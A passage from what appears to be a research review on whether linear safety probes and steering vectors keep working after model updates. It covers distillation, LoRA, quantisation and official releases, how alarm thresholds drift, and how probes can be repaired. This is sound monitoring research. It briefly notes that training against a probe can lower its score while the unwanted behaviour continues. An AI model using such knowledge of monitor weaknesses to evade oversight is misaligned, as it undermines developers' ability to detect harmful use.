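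Reinforcement learning seems to disturb probes much less than distillation does. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tested one checkpoint per family that another team had trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone. The old probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. The average cosine similarity between these checkpoints' activations and the base model's was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. Two vectors of equal length differ by about 2% of their length at a cosine of 0.9998, and by 65% at 0.79.

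Tsatsos left these checkpoints out of the main study because the models had changed too little to test whether a probe survives change. These checkpoints show that some reinforcement learning doesn't harm probes, but longer training could have a larger effect. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* followed a longer reinforcement learning run on code, which trained the Olmo 3 7B base model for 2,400 steps. When the model had to track ten items, its recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while a refitted probe's performance showed no clear trend. The information apparently stayed available as the model got worse at using it, though the paper cautions that the lack of a clear trend doesn't prove that nothing changed.

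### Do base-trained probes last longer than later ones?

*The Base Case*, another anonymous paper under review at ACL Rolling Review, claims in its full title that safety probes trained on the base model "best withstand post-training and fine-tuning". If supervised fine-tuning causes most of the loss, probes fitted after that stage should instead hold up better than those fitted before it. The paper trained probes on the base and post-trained checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 8B, then applied each one without retraining to the other checkpoints and to fine-tuned versions of the final model.

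According to Shire and Kim, the probes still ranked inputs correctly after the model was updated, but their alarm thresholds shifted. The thresholds shifted less when the update started from an already post-trained checkpoint than when it started from the base model. So the first step after pretraining is the most disruptive, even in this paper, which favours base-trained probes.

Both findings can be true. A probe fitted to a base model can't rely on features that chat training creates or strengthens, and later training may be most likely to alter those features again. Nobody seems to have tested this possible explanation.

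The claim that base-trained probes last longer needs confirmation from more than two model families. Even if it holds, those probes aren't necessarily the best ones to use. Suppose a base-trained probe has an AUC of 0.90 on every checkpoint, while a probe fitted after supervised fine-tuning starts at 0.95 and falls to 0.92. The second probe is still better on the final model. This could easily happen in practice, since new probes usually do better on post-trained models than on base models.

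The more basic finding, that rankings usually survive, has wider support. Shire and Kim tested frozen probes for harmful prompts across 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters, including six updates from a base model to its chat version. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset as well, and AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 comparisons. They also cite a third anonymous submission, *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift*, which found that rankings also survive for probes that predict the errors of vision-language models.

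### When does the ranking suffer?

*NeuroFilter* (2026), by Das and Fioretto, reports worse transfer. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B to detect privacy attacks in an insurance scenario, then applied them to the model's chat version. Accuracy fell at most layers, although probes at several later layers still worked well. Results were similar for the 14-billion-parameter model and for a coding version of the 7B model. Das and Fioretto advise retraining the probes after fine-tuning because this takes little compute.

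Accuracy depends on a threshold, so a uniform shift in scores could explain part of this fall. But the scores also became noisier, which suggests that the two classes overlapped more. Shire and Kim also tested the same pair of Qwen models and found almost no change in AUC. They read one layer, chosen for its performance on the source checkpoint, whereas Das and Fioretto examined many. Layer choice probably isn't the whole explanation, because Tsatsos also tried a mean-difference classifier at every layer and found an average loss of at most 0.030 in AUC. The tasks also differ, and a probe for privacy attacks may depend on features that chat training changes more.

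When a base-model probe fails on a fine-tuned model, the property it detects may sometimes still be present in altered coordinates. An abstract from MATS, a research training programme, reports that simple transformations of the representation space partly explain some of these failures. Du and colleagues' truthfulness probes transferred well to Mistral's chat version, but they excluded a supervised fine-tune of Mistral because that model did no better than guessing on the test statements. The published averages therefore leave out a successor on which transfer might have failed.

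The token that a probe reads may matter as much as the layer. Tsatsos's probes read the prompt's own words, where Laubrock also found the best transfer. Even there, Laubrock found that d′ fell by 0.54 in one case, in the top layers of OLMo 2. In a secondary analysis, Shire and Kim read only the last position of the formatted prompt, and AUC fell by 0.048 between the OLMo 2 7B base model and its supervised successor. They also reselected the layer and probe settings for this analysis, so the position may not be the only cause.

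Tsatsos ran the chat models without their chat templates. This makes the comparison cleaner, but a probe in a chat product usually has to work on formatted conversations, which a probe from the base model was not trained on. The results also come mostly from large official releases, and Duan found bigger losses after some small adapter updates.

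## Which updates make a frozen probe fail, and can it be repaired?

Models also change outside official releases, such as when a company quantises a chat model or trains a small adapter for one customer. Duan tested frozen probes on twelve updates of this kind. Quantisation rarely harmed the probes much, but adapters caused large drops in AUC in 45% of the tests.

### Twelve small updates

Duan trained linear probes for four properties on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The harmfulness probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The privacy probe separates text containing concrete personal information from similar text without it, and the high-stakes probe separates high-stakes from low-stakes situations in synthetic prompts. The refusal probe separates XSTest's unsafe prompts from its safe ones, so it predicts whether a model should refuse rather than whether it will. All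 the probes use activations at the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, from one of six layers between 4 and 24.

Five of the updates only quantise the model. Three are rank-16 LoRA adapters, trained for general instruction following, for safety, or for rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more merge these adapters into the model's weights. The last is a QLoRA adapter trained for safety on a model quantised to 4 bits. Duan trained five versions of each probe on different subsets of the data. Three of the quantisation methods were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 combinations, or "cells", of model, property, update, layer and probe version.

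Before the full experiment, Duan set two criteria for failure. A drop in AUC counts as large if it is at least 0.05, and a probe counts as unusable if its AUC after the update is below 0.70. Every probe had an AUC of at least 0.75 before the update.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the method | 1.9% | 0% |
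| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast holds for any cut-off between 0.03 and 0.07, with quantisation causing large drops in less than 7% of cells and adapters in more than 35%.

The number of cells makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Merging an adapter makes almost no difference to the model's computations, and nearly the same cells failed either way, so the merged results mostly repeat the LoRA results. The five versions of each probe also share most of their training data. The adapter figures come from only four training runs per model. Duan did retrain the safety adapter with other random seeds, and the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024.

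### Which properties are most fragile?

| Property | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Large drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

A third of the cells in each row are quantisation cells, where the probes rarely failed. Among the adapter cells alone, large drops occurred in 82–86% for the privacy probes and 8–12% for the refusal probes.

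The fixed cut-off of 0.05 exaggerates the differences between properties. If scores follow normal distributions, a refusal probe whose AUC falls from 0.993 to 0.943 has lost 35% of its d′, while a privacy probe that falls from 0.848 to 0.798 has lost only 19%. A refusal probe therefore has to deteriorate much more before Duan counts its drop as large. The privacy probes still seem to be the most fragile. Their median change corresponds to losing roughly 31% of d′, compared with 8–12% for the other three properties.

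Duan suggests that personal information is a fine detail that training can easily displace, and that the model may represent it along directions where activations vary little. The privacy adapter was also trained on this kind of text, but that can't be the main reason, because in a smaller experiment with three of the updates, the privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC under each one, including safety training.

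A small drop in AUC can still matter when a probe is used as an alarm. The high-stakes probes' AUC fell by a median of only 0.014, but at a threshold that flags 1% of negatives, the share of positives they caught fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

### Did training erase the signal or move it?

To find out, Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells and calculated how much of the lost AUC they recovered:

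recovered share = (new probe's AUC − frozen probe's AUC) / (original AUC − frozen probe's AUC).

A new probe recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. If a frozen probe had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, a new one would typically reach 0.948. The updated models therefore still contained nearly all the information that a linear probe needs, but the old probe weights no longer extracted it as well. This doesn't prove that the same feature survived in a new direction, because a new probe could reach the same AUC by using a different cue.

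Duan didn't train any of these adapters to influence a probe. Training that targets a probe's score is a separate problem because, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns, the score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues.

### Repairing a probe without labels

If the information has only moved, a developer may be able to translate the new activations back into the old coordinates and keep the old probe. Duan calls this label-free realignment. It has three steps:

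1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the source checkpoint and the updated model, and save both activations for each prompt, h and h′, at the probe's layer.
2. Fit a matrix A so that Ah′ is as close as possible to h across these prompts.
3. For each new prompt, multiply the updated model's activation by A before giving it to the old probe, so that the score is w·(Ah′) + b.

Duan doesn't specify how to fit A. When Shire and Kim tested realignment, they tried an orthogonal Procrustes map, which allows only rotations and reflections, and ridge regression, which minimises

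Σ ‖h − Ah′‖² + λ‖A‖².

The penalty λ keeps the entries of A small. The repaired score equals (Aᵀw)·h′ + b, so it is also a linear probe, with weights Aᵀw. With ridge regression, training a linear model on the new activations to predict w·h, the old probe's score without its offset, would give exactly the same weights. The method needs no human labels because the old model and the old probe supply the training targets.

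The repaired probe therefore learns to copy the old probe's mistakes along with its correct answers. The unlabelled prompts also have to include the kinds of input that matter, since a map fitted only on cooking questions may capture little about where the updated model represents personal information.

Duan tried realignment on 216 cells, using separate prompts to fit the maps. In 105 of them, the frozen probe hadn't lost enough to need repair. Realignment succeeded in all of the other 111, where success meant recovering at least half of the lost AUC or bringing AUC above 0.70. These were 51 cells for personal information, 27 for harmfulness, 24 for high stakes and 9 for refusal.

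This test is lenient, since a probe that had dropped from 0.90 to 0.69 would pass by reaching 0.71. On average, though, the probes recovered almost completely. The privacy probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally, and the harmfulness probes to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on comparing the two models on the same text.

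Duan also prepared more demanding repairs, including one with a few new labels and full retraining, but did not need them in any cell. Realignment may not always work this well. Shire and Kim report that *Fighting the Drift* found realignment often closed much of the gap to a refitted probe, but sometimes fell short or made the frozen probe worse. They also found that realignment can preserve AUC without restoring the intended error rate at the old threshold.

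A developer who has kept the original labelled prompts may not need realignment. Labels that describe the prompts, such as whether a prompt contains personal information, are still correct after the update, so the developer can refit the probe. Realignment is more useful when the labelled data is no longer available, or when the labels describe the old model's behaviour.

### Can a developer predict which probes will fail?

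Duan trained several standard machine learning models to predict how much a probe's AUC would change, without testing the probe on the updated model. The inputs included the type of update, the property, the layer, the original probe's accuracy, and how far apart the two classes were in the source checkpoint. Duan compared these predictions with those from lookup tables, which use the average change in similar past cases. The results table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes when the training data left out one update, property, model or family of updates.

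| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One property | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

The learned predictor would be useful for deciding what to check first. When only 30% of the cells could be rechecked, it found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did.

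But the gains for new updates are probably overstated. When Duan left out the merged LoRA adapters, the training data still contained the unmerged versions, which had nearly identical results. No test left out every kind of fine-tuning at once. The third row is the closest match for a developer with a new model, and the gain there was only 0.026, about half of what Duan had required for success. Two models are also too few to show how results vary between models.

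### Probes that compare inputs with examples

Instead of repairing an ordinary probe, a developer could try to build one that is less sensitive to updates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by how similar it is to a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. If a₁ to a_k are the anchors' activations, the probe reads k angles instead of the entries of h:

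rᵢ = arccos(h·aᵢ / (‖h‖ ‖aᵢ‖)).

Anchored probes are mainly meant for transfer between models that were pretrained separately and therefore have different axes, and often different widths. In Bakker and Louizos's main tests, ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance. When Bakker and Louizos used the other models to choose the best probe to transfer, anchored probes moved between various models kept, on average for each type of task, at least 85% of the amount by which their AUC exceeded 0.5. However, a transferred probe for whether a maths solution would be correct had an AUC of only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.787.

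Bakker and Louizos also tested whether anchored probes survive updates. They trained probes on XSTest for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then used LoRA or QLoRA to fine-tune the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusal. One kind of anchored probe used a single layer, and the other, which they call global, joined the activations from six layers into one vector before computing the angles. The table gives the range of average changes in AUC over the four updates of each model.

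| Model | Ordinary probe | Single-layer anchored probe | Global anchored probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.098 to −0.080 | −0.074 to −0.040 | −0.042 to −0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.081 to −0.048 | −0.130 to −0.065 | −0.012 to −0.001 |

The global probes were clearly the best, but the anchors may not be the reason. On the 7B model, the single-layer anchored probes did worse than the ordinary ones. The global probes may have done better because they read six layers at once, since an update that disturbs one layer may leave the others intact. The experiment didn't test this with an ordinary probe that read all six layers.

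The global probes also had an advantage from the start, with AUCs of 0.993 on the 3B model and 0.995 on the 7B model. The largest loss on the 3B model lowered AUC to about 0.951, which is still good, but the probe lost about a third of its d′.

The benefit also doesn't seem to come from cancelling out a rotation. Bakker and Louizos normally kept the anchors' activations from the original model. If an update had simply rotated the whole activation space, recomputing them with the updated model would have restored every angle exactly. But recomputing them made little difference to the global probes in some cases and made the probes worse in others. After 512 examples of LoRA training on the 3B model, for instance, it increased the loss from 0.036 to 0.065.

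These experiments also complicate two of Duan's findings about updates. Duan describes QLoRA as especially damaging, but compared one QLoRA adapter trained for safety with an average over LoRA adapters trained for three purposes. When Bakker and Louizos used the same kind of refusal data for both methods, QLoRA was not consistently worse. On the 3B model, 4-bit quantisation alone lowered the ordinary probes' AUC by 0.036 on average, with most of the drop coming from one of the six layers. If the other five had lost nothing, that layer's AUC would have fallen by about 0.22, so probes are worth a quick check even after quantisation alone.

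### Why are these losses larger than on official releases?

The results so far seem to conflict. Probes usually kept their AUC on official releases, even though these involve far more training than a small adapter does.

| Study | Updates | Layers | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsatsos | Official chat and distilled models | One, chosen | −0.011 to +0.027 |
| Shire and Kim | Official releases | One, chosen | At most 0.006 in either direction |
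| Shire and Kim | Their own LoRA adapters | One, chosen | Median −0.009 |
| Duan | LoRA adapters | Six, pooled | Median −0.037 |
| Bakker and Louizos | LoRA and QLoRA adapters | Six, averaged | Mean −0.098 to −0.048 |

**Layers.** The two studies with small losses each used a layer that had worked well in the source checkpoint, whereas the other two included weaker layers. Shire and Kim also tested every second layer on their first group of releases. Layer choice mattered, since AUC fell by as much as 0.106 at the worst layer. But only 2 of 156 combinations of layer, dataset and update (about 1%) met either of Duan's criteria for failure, compared with 45% of Duan's adapter cells. Layer choice can therefore explain only a small part of the gap between the studies.

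Probes for personal information account for 360 of the 768 large drops Duan found. Without those probes, adapters still caused large drops in about 32% of cells. The harmfulness probes failed in at least half of the adapter cells, even though they used WildGuardMix, a dataset on which Shire and Kim found almost no change after official updates.

Results for the same property also differ between studies of adapters. Duan's refusal probes were the most stable of the four, but Bakker and Louizos, using the same prompts and six layers, found average losses above 0.05 in seven of their eight updates. How fragile a probe is therefore can't depend on the property alone.

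**Token position.** Duan's probes read only the last token of the formatted prompt, where Laubrock, as well as Shire and Kim, had seen larger losses on official releases. In the main results with small losses, Tsatsos, like Shire and Kim, averaged over more of the prompt. On the OLMo 2 update where AUC had fallen by 0.048 at the last token, it rose by 0.003 when Shire and Kim averaged over the user's message. However, the two tests may also have used different layers.

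Duan also tested probes on the model's response in 12 cells. Their AUC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for the probes on the prompt. Fine-tuning directly trains the response, so it makes sense that activations there would change more.

**Training data.** An official release is trained on a broad mix of tasks, whereas an adapter may be trained on only one, which could distort the features that task uses. The harmfulness probes fit this explanation, since they lost only 0.017 after privacy training and much more after safety training, but the refusal probes don't, since they stayed mostly stable after safety training.

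Shire and Kim provide a better test with their own adapters, which they trained on Mistral-7B at the same LoRA rank as Duan, using two safety datasets and one general dataset. The largest drop in AUC at the chosen layer was 0.047, and the median drop was about a quarter of Duan's. Narrow training data alone therefore isn't enough to cause losses as large as Duan's.

The amount of training doesn't explain the gap either. In all three of Shire and Kim's datasets, the average activation on benign prompts had moved further after 25 steps than after 100 or 400. Bakker and Louizos found no consistent increase in losses between 256 and 512 examples. A brief update may therefore still harm a probe.

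**How the probe was fitted.** A probe fitted to little data can rely on accidental patterns that an update easily disturbs. Shire and Kim trained each probe on 3,200 prompts with a strong penalty on large weights, while Duan used at most about 600 prompts per probe. When Shire and Kim used a weaker, default penalty, their worst drop at any layer grew from 0.106 to 0.157. But Tsatsos used the default penalty with only about 400 prompts and found only small losses, so the fitting method is at most a contributing factor.

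Shire and Kim do not explain the difference, because the studies vary in model, data, task and amount of training all at once. Of the possible reasons, token position seems the most likely to matter a lot, because it is the only one linked to clearly larger losses on official releases in two separate studies. A direct test could use Duan's adapters to compare last-token probes with probes that average over the user's message, keeping the layers and training prompts the same.

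## Why can a probe that still ranks well fail at its alarm threshold?

An update can also make a probe fail as an alarm by moving some prompts' scores across the threshold. AUC may not change when this happens, because it depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same if they all shift by the same amount or stretch by the same factor.

### A small shift and a large change in false alarms

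Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.326 then flags 1% of benign prompts. After an update, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.1. The old threshold is now only

(2.326 − 0.5) / 1.1 = 1.66

standard deviations above the mean, so it flags 4.85% of benign prompts. The new mean alone would have raised the rate to 3.4%, and the new spread alone to 1.7%.

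If harmful scores change in the same way, every old score s becomes 1.1s + 0.5, so the order stays the same. If the harmful scores started with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, AUC is 0.983 before and after, and the probe catches 91% of harmful prompts at the same threshold, up from 75%.

How far the false-alarm rate exceeds its target depends on the target chosen. A threshold set to flag 5% of benign prompts would flag 14.9% after the same update. This is about three times the target rather than nearly five times, but it adds more false alarms in absolute terms.

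### Eighteen tests of a frozen threshold

Shire and Kim measured this on the 16 public model updates whose AUC results appeared earlier. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the old model, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the new one. They say a probe "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and "fails open" if the rate falls by half or more. With 1,000 benign prompts, a 1% threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so it depends heavily on which prompts are in the set. To reduce the effect of that selection, they repeated each measurement over 1,000 random divisions of the benign prompts and averaged the results.

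The first phase had nine tests on seven updates, six from a base model to its chat version and one from the Llama 3 base model to Llama 3.1. The threshold failed closed in eight of the nine tests. The second phase had nine updates, which were either new versions of chat models or single steps of post-training. The threshold failed closed on two of them and failed open on one. The table shows seven of the 18 tests.

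| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught, old → new | AUC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Llama 3 8B base to Llama 3.1 8B base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
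| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning to DPO | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

The first four rows use Aegis 2.0 and the last three use WildGuardMix, so the shares of harmful prompts caught aren't comparable between the two groups.

In the worst case, Mistral's false-positive rate rose about 15-fold, from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table gives 17.4 because it averages the ratio over the random divisions.) AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests. Duan's criteria for a stale probe use only AUC, so no probe in these tests would have been classed as stale.

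Four of the eleven failures were borderline, since their ranges over the random divisions included a ratio below 2. The Mistral result wasn't borderline, since its range was 10 to 33. Different hardware doesn't explain that result, because when Shire and Kim ran identical Mistral weights on two types of GPU, the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value. In the first phase, they also replaced the linear probes with small neural networks, and the false-positive rate still at least doubled in seven of the nine tests.

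In all ten tests where the probe failed closed, it caught more harmful prompts than before but also raised more false alarms, which users would probably complain about. It failed open only once, after the update from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral's chat model, when it raised hardly any false alarms but caught only half as many harmful prompts. A developer could easily mistake that for an improvement, especially if they only tracked complaints. One case is too few to say how common this kind of failure is.

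### Why the two phases can't be compared directly

Failures were more common in the step from base to chat (eight in nine) than in later updates (three in nine), but the difference may not be due to the type of update, because the two phases differed in several other ways. In the first, both models received the prompt without a chat template, and the probe averaged over all its tokens. In the second, chat models received the prompt inside their templates, and the probe averaged over only the user's message. The second phase also used only WildGuardMix, and Shire and Kim chose its updates by a rule they had fixed in advance, whereas no written rule survives for the first.

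The templates may have caused some failures. Llama 3.1's chat template adds a default system message that Llama 3's lacks, and the OLMo 2 base model received plain text while its fine-tuned version received templated text. These were the two updates that failed closed in the second phase. When Shire and Kim probed only the last position of the formatted prompt, the Llama update failed open and the OLMo update didn't fail, but they had also reselected the layer and probe settings for this test.

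The OLMo 2 results offer some evidence that the first step after pretraining matters most. The false-positive rate rose almost sixfold at supervised fine-tuning, then by only 5% to 6% at each of the next two steps. Templates can't fully explain the first rise, because the rate also tripled between the base and final OLMo 2 models in the first phase, where both read plain text. *The Base Case* likewise found smaller threshold shifts for updates that start from a post-trained checkpoint.

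### How much do the mean and spread explain?

Shire and Kim tested whether real updates behave like the worked example. Their model takes the benign scores' mean and standard deviation on the old checkpoint, μ₀ and σ₀, and on the new one, μ₁ and σ₁. It then moves each old score x to

μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the moved scores reach the threshold. In the example, it turns x into 0.5 + 1.1x. Real scores needn't follow a normal distribution, because the formula keeps whatever shape the old scores had.

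For the second phase, the researchers recorded their predictions about the model's accuracy before any scores existed. In 90.5% of the 63 combinations of update and layer they examined, the model's estimate of the change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change. A simpler version that used only the mean was that accurate in 73% of them.

The 90.5% somewhat overstates how well the full model predicts changes, because the rate barely changed in 41 of the 63 combinations, and a model that always predicted "no change" would have got all of those right. Among the 22 where the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was right in 17 and the mean-only version in 9. In the first phase, where many more rates changed, the full model was right in 103 of 120 such combinations and the mean-only version in 32. The spread therefore matters a great deal,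 and correcting only a probe's offset would often not be enough.

This model can explain the effect of an update but not forecast it, because it uses the mean and spread of the same benign scores whose false-positive rate it estimates. A developer has to run the updated model to get those scores.

### Why safety training can raise benign scores

The average benign score changes by w·δ, where δ is now the average shift in benign activations. This change depends on the length of the shift and its angle to the probe's direction. Shire and Kim measured both in their adapters for Mistral-7B, with length in standard deviations of each activation entry.

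After 25 training steps, the average benign activation at layer 12 had moved by 28.9 with the adapter trained on general instructions and by 51.2 with the adapter trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The cosine between the shift and the probe's direction was −0.0013 for the general adapter and 0.0408 for the safety adapter. The movement along the probe's direction, which is the shift's length times this cosine, was therefore about −0.04 for the general adapter and +2.1 for the safety adapter.

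Both adapters' shifts were nearly perpendicular to the probe. A random direction would typically have a cosine of about ±0.012 with the probe, and the safety adapter's shift was only about three times as closely aligned as that. But the shift was so long that even this slight alignment raised the false-positive rate. At the worst layer, the rate reached 21 times its target with the safety adapter and 1.6 times with the general one.

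Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. This is plausible, since a model trained to refuse may come to treat all prompts as more likely to be harmful, but each adapter came from a single training run. A second safety dataset gave similar results, though its conversations contained some of the test prompts.

### Checking the threshold without new labels

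A developer who has stored the benign prompts used to set the threshold can run them through the updated model and count how many now reach it. Shire and Kim tested this check on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase. It flagged 93.6% of the cases where the false-positive rate on other benign prompts had doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUC flagged 1.9% of them. The count also correctly passed 88.6% of the remaining cases.

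Counting the stored prompts that score above the threshold leads to some mistakes, because only about ten of the 1,000 lie above a 1% threshold. An alternative is to estimate the mean and standard deviation from all 1,000 scores, then calculate the rate as if the scores were normally distributed. This worked about as well as counting, finding 91.8% of the failures and passing 89.8% of the rest.

General measures of change were less useful. A statistical test for any difference between the old and new benign scores detected 96.6% of the failures, but it passed only 54.3% of the harmless cases, because scores can change without much effect near the threshold. Comparing the models' activations can also be misleading. Linear CKA, a standard similarity measure with a maximum of 1, was at least 0.993 between the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 base models at every layer tested, yet the probe's false-positive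 rate tripled.

### Re-setting the threshold

If the rate has moved, the developer can correct it by scoring the same benign prompts with the old probe on the updated model, then picking a new threshold that 1% of them reach. In the worked example, the new threshold is 0.5 + 1.1 × 2.326 = 3.06. The probe's weights don't change, and nobody has to label anything.

This worked in all nine first-phase tests. The average false-positive rate returned to 0.98 to 1.02 times its target with stored benign prompts, and to 0.96 to 1.02 times with fresh prompts from the same dataset.

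Those are averages over many random divisions, and a developer gets only one. Shire and Kim calculate that if a developer re-set the threshold using 1,000 benign prompts and a 1% target, the resulting rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points, so it could quite easily be 0.6% or 1.4%. The rate varies more with smaller samples. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) used only 100 benign prompts to re-set a probe's threshold after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, with a target of 5%, and the rate on new benign prompts was between 4% and 9%.

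According to Shire and Kim, *The Base Case* found that thresholds set for a 5% target rate drifted, and it re-set each one to match the old threshold's decisions on benign inputs. This restored the rate only if those inputs came from the same population the developer had used to validate the original threshold.

In Shire and Kim's tests, a probe's false-positive rate on WildGuardMix rose by only 17% when Microsoft updated Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini. On XSTest's safe prompts, which sound dangerous, the same probe and threshold produced 2.2 times as many false alarms as before the update. Re-setting the threshold on WildGuardMix would have moved it only slightly and probably left most of the XSTest increase in place. A developer whose users often ask about killing Python processes would therefore need such questions among the stored prompts used to re-set the threshold.

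The threshold still needs checking when the target is looser. Six of Shire and Kim's 18 tests failed at a 5% target, compared with eleven at 1%. The five that failed only at 1% had all been fairly close to the cut-off, with rates 2.1 to 3.2 times the old ones at 1% and 1.6 to 1.8 times at 5%. The problem was more visible at 5% when measured by whether the error exceeded the old model's own sampling noise. By that measure, it was clear in six of seven updates tested on Aegis 2.0, compared with two at 1%, partly because there is less noise when more prompts lie above the threshold.

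### Why repairing the activations often misses the target

Realignment, which maps the new activations back into the old coordinates, restored AUC in Duan's tests but was much less reliable at restoring the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim kept the old threshold and tried realignment on nine cases from each phase and on their nine adapter runs. The false-positive rate was more than a factor of 1.5 away from its target in all 27 when they used ridge regression, and in 13 when they used a map that allows only rotations and reflections.

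This doesn't contradict Duan's result, because success in Duan's tests depended only on the order of the prompts' scores. A map can restore that order without restoring the scores' original scale. Ridge regression tends to pull its predictions towards the average, which could make the repaired scores less spread out than the originals. In the worked example, a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1 would lower the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.5%. Shire and Kim's tests of this explanation gave mixed results, so it may be only part of the reason.

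Another repair re-estimates the mean and standard deviation used to standardise each activation entry. It brought the false-alarm rate to between 1.0 and 1.7 times its target, but only when the estimates came from half harmful and half benign prompts, like the probe's training set. With ordinary traffic, of which 1% was harmful, the rate was 5 to 24 times its target, and the repair was worse than doing nothing in eight of nine tests. During training, zero was the midpoint between harmful and benign prompts. Re-estimating the mean from nearly all benign prompts moves zero to the typical benign prompt, which the probe then scores as if it were at the midpoint, so benign scores rise.

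Developers can also use live traffic to reset the threshold, choosing one that flags the same share of traffic as before. This method was accurate while harmful prompts stayed at 1% of traffic. When they rose to 5%, the extra harmful prompts used up the fixed share of flags, and the threshold became too strict. On Aegis 2.0, the probe then caught only 21–23% of harmful prompts. Setting the threshold on stored benign prompts avoids this problem because their mix doesn't change.

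### The harmful prompts that get through

Scores on benign prompts can't show how many harmful prompts the probe catches. In the worked example, two updates could both leave the benign scores at mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while one leaves the harmful scores at mean 3 and the other lowers them to mean 2. Every check on benign prompts would give the same result for both, and re-setting the threshold would change nothing. But the probe would catch 75% of harmful prompts after the first update and only 37% after the second.

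In Shire and Kim's first phase, probes with a reset threshold usually caught about the same share of harmful prompts as before the update, or a larger one. The exception was Mistral, where resetting the threshold to a 1% false-positive rate left the probe catching 35% of the harmful prompts in Aegis 2.0, down from 40% before the update, and 63% of those in WildGuardMix, down from 71%. After the update but before the reset, it had caught 79% on Aegis 2.0, but only by also flagging 15% of benign prompts.

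The loss can be much larger after other kinds of training. In the Llama-3.1-8B experiment from *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, the probe's lowest accuracy across the tested cases was 50% with the old threshold and 59.5% with a reset one. The test had equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, and at most 9% of the benign ones raised false alarms, so at 59.5% accuracy the probe caught no more than 28% of the harmful prompts. To find such a loss, a developer also has to keep some labelled harmful prompts and score them on every new version.

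## Do steering vectors keep working on later versions of a model?

Steering is a stricter test of persistence than probing, because a steering vector also needs the later layers to respond to it as they did in the original model. Even one later layer can matter. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a vector to improve the maths accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and added it just before the last layer. Accuracy was lower when they added it after that layer, where it could act only on the output scores. Much of the effect came from how the last layer's feed-forward part processed the vector, so updating that part's weights alone could weaken the effect.

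The right steering strength may change too. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) steered the small chat model Phi-3 to write shorter answers. The answer to one prompt fell from 324 words without steering to 203 at strength 10, 81 at 20 and 23 at 40. If a later version responded half as strongly, a developer still using strength 20 might get an answer more than twice as long as intended. Too much strength is also risky, since steering sometimes made the models repeat themselves or write nonsense.

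For format instructions, Stolfo and colleagues set the strength separately for every token:

c = z̄ − h·u,

where u is the steering direction with length 1 and z̄ is the average of h·u on prompts that contain the instruction. Adding cu to h brings its component along u to exactly z̄. This adjusts for differences between tokens, but z̄ still comes from one checkpoint. On a successor, the developer would have to measure it again.

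A vector can also fail without any update. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors taken from prompts that asked for a certain style, and found that many of the traits became much weaker when the model summarised text or wrote emails. A weak effect after an update can therefore be attributed to the update only if the vector worked on the same task in the source checkpoint.

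### From a chat model back to its base model

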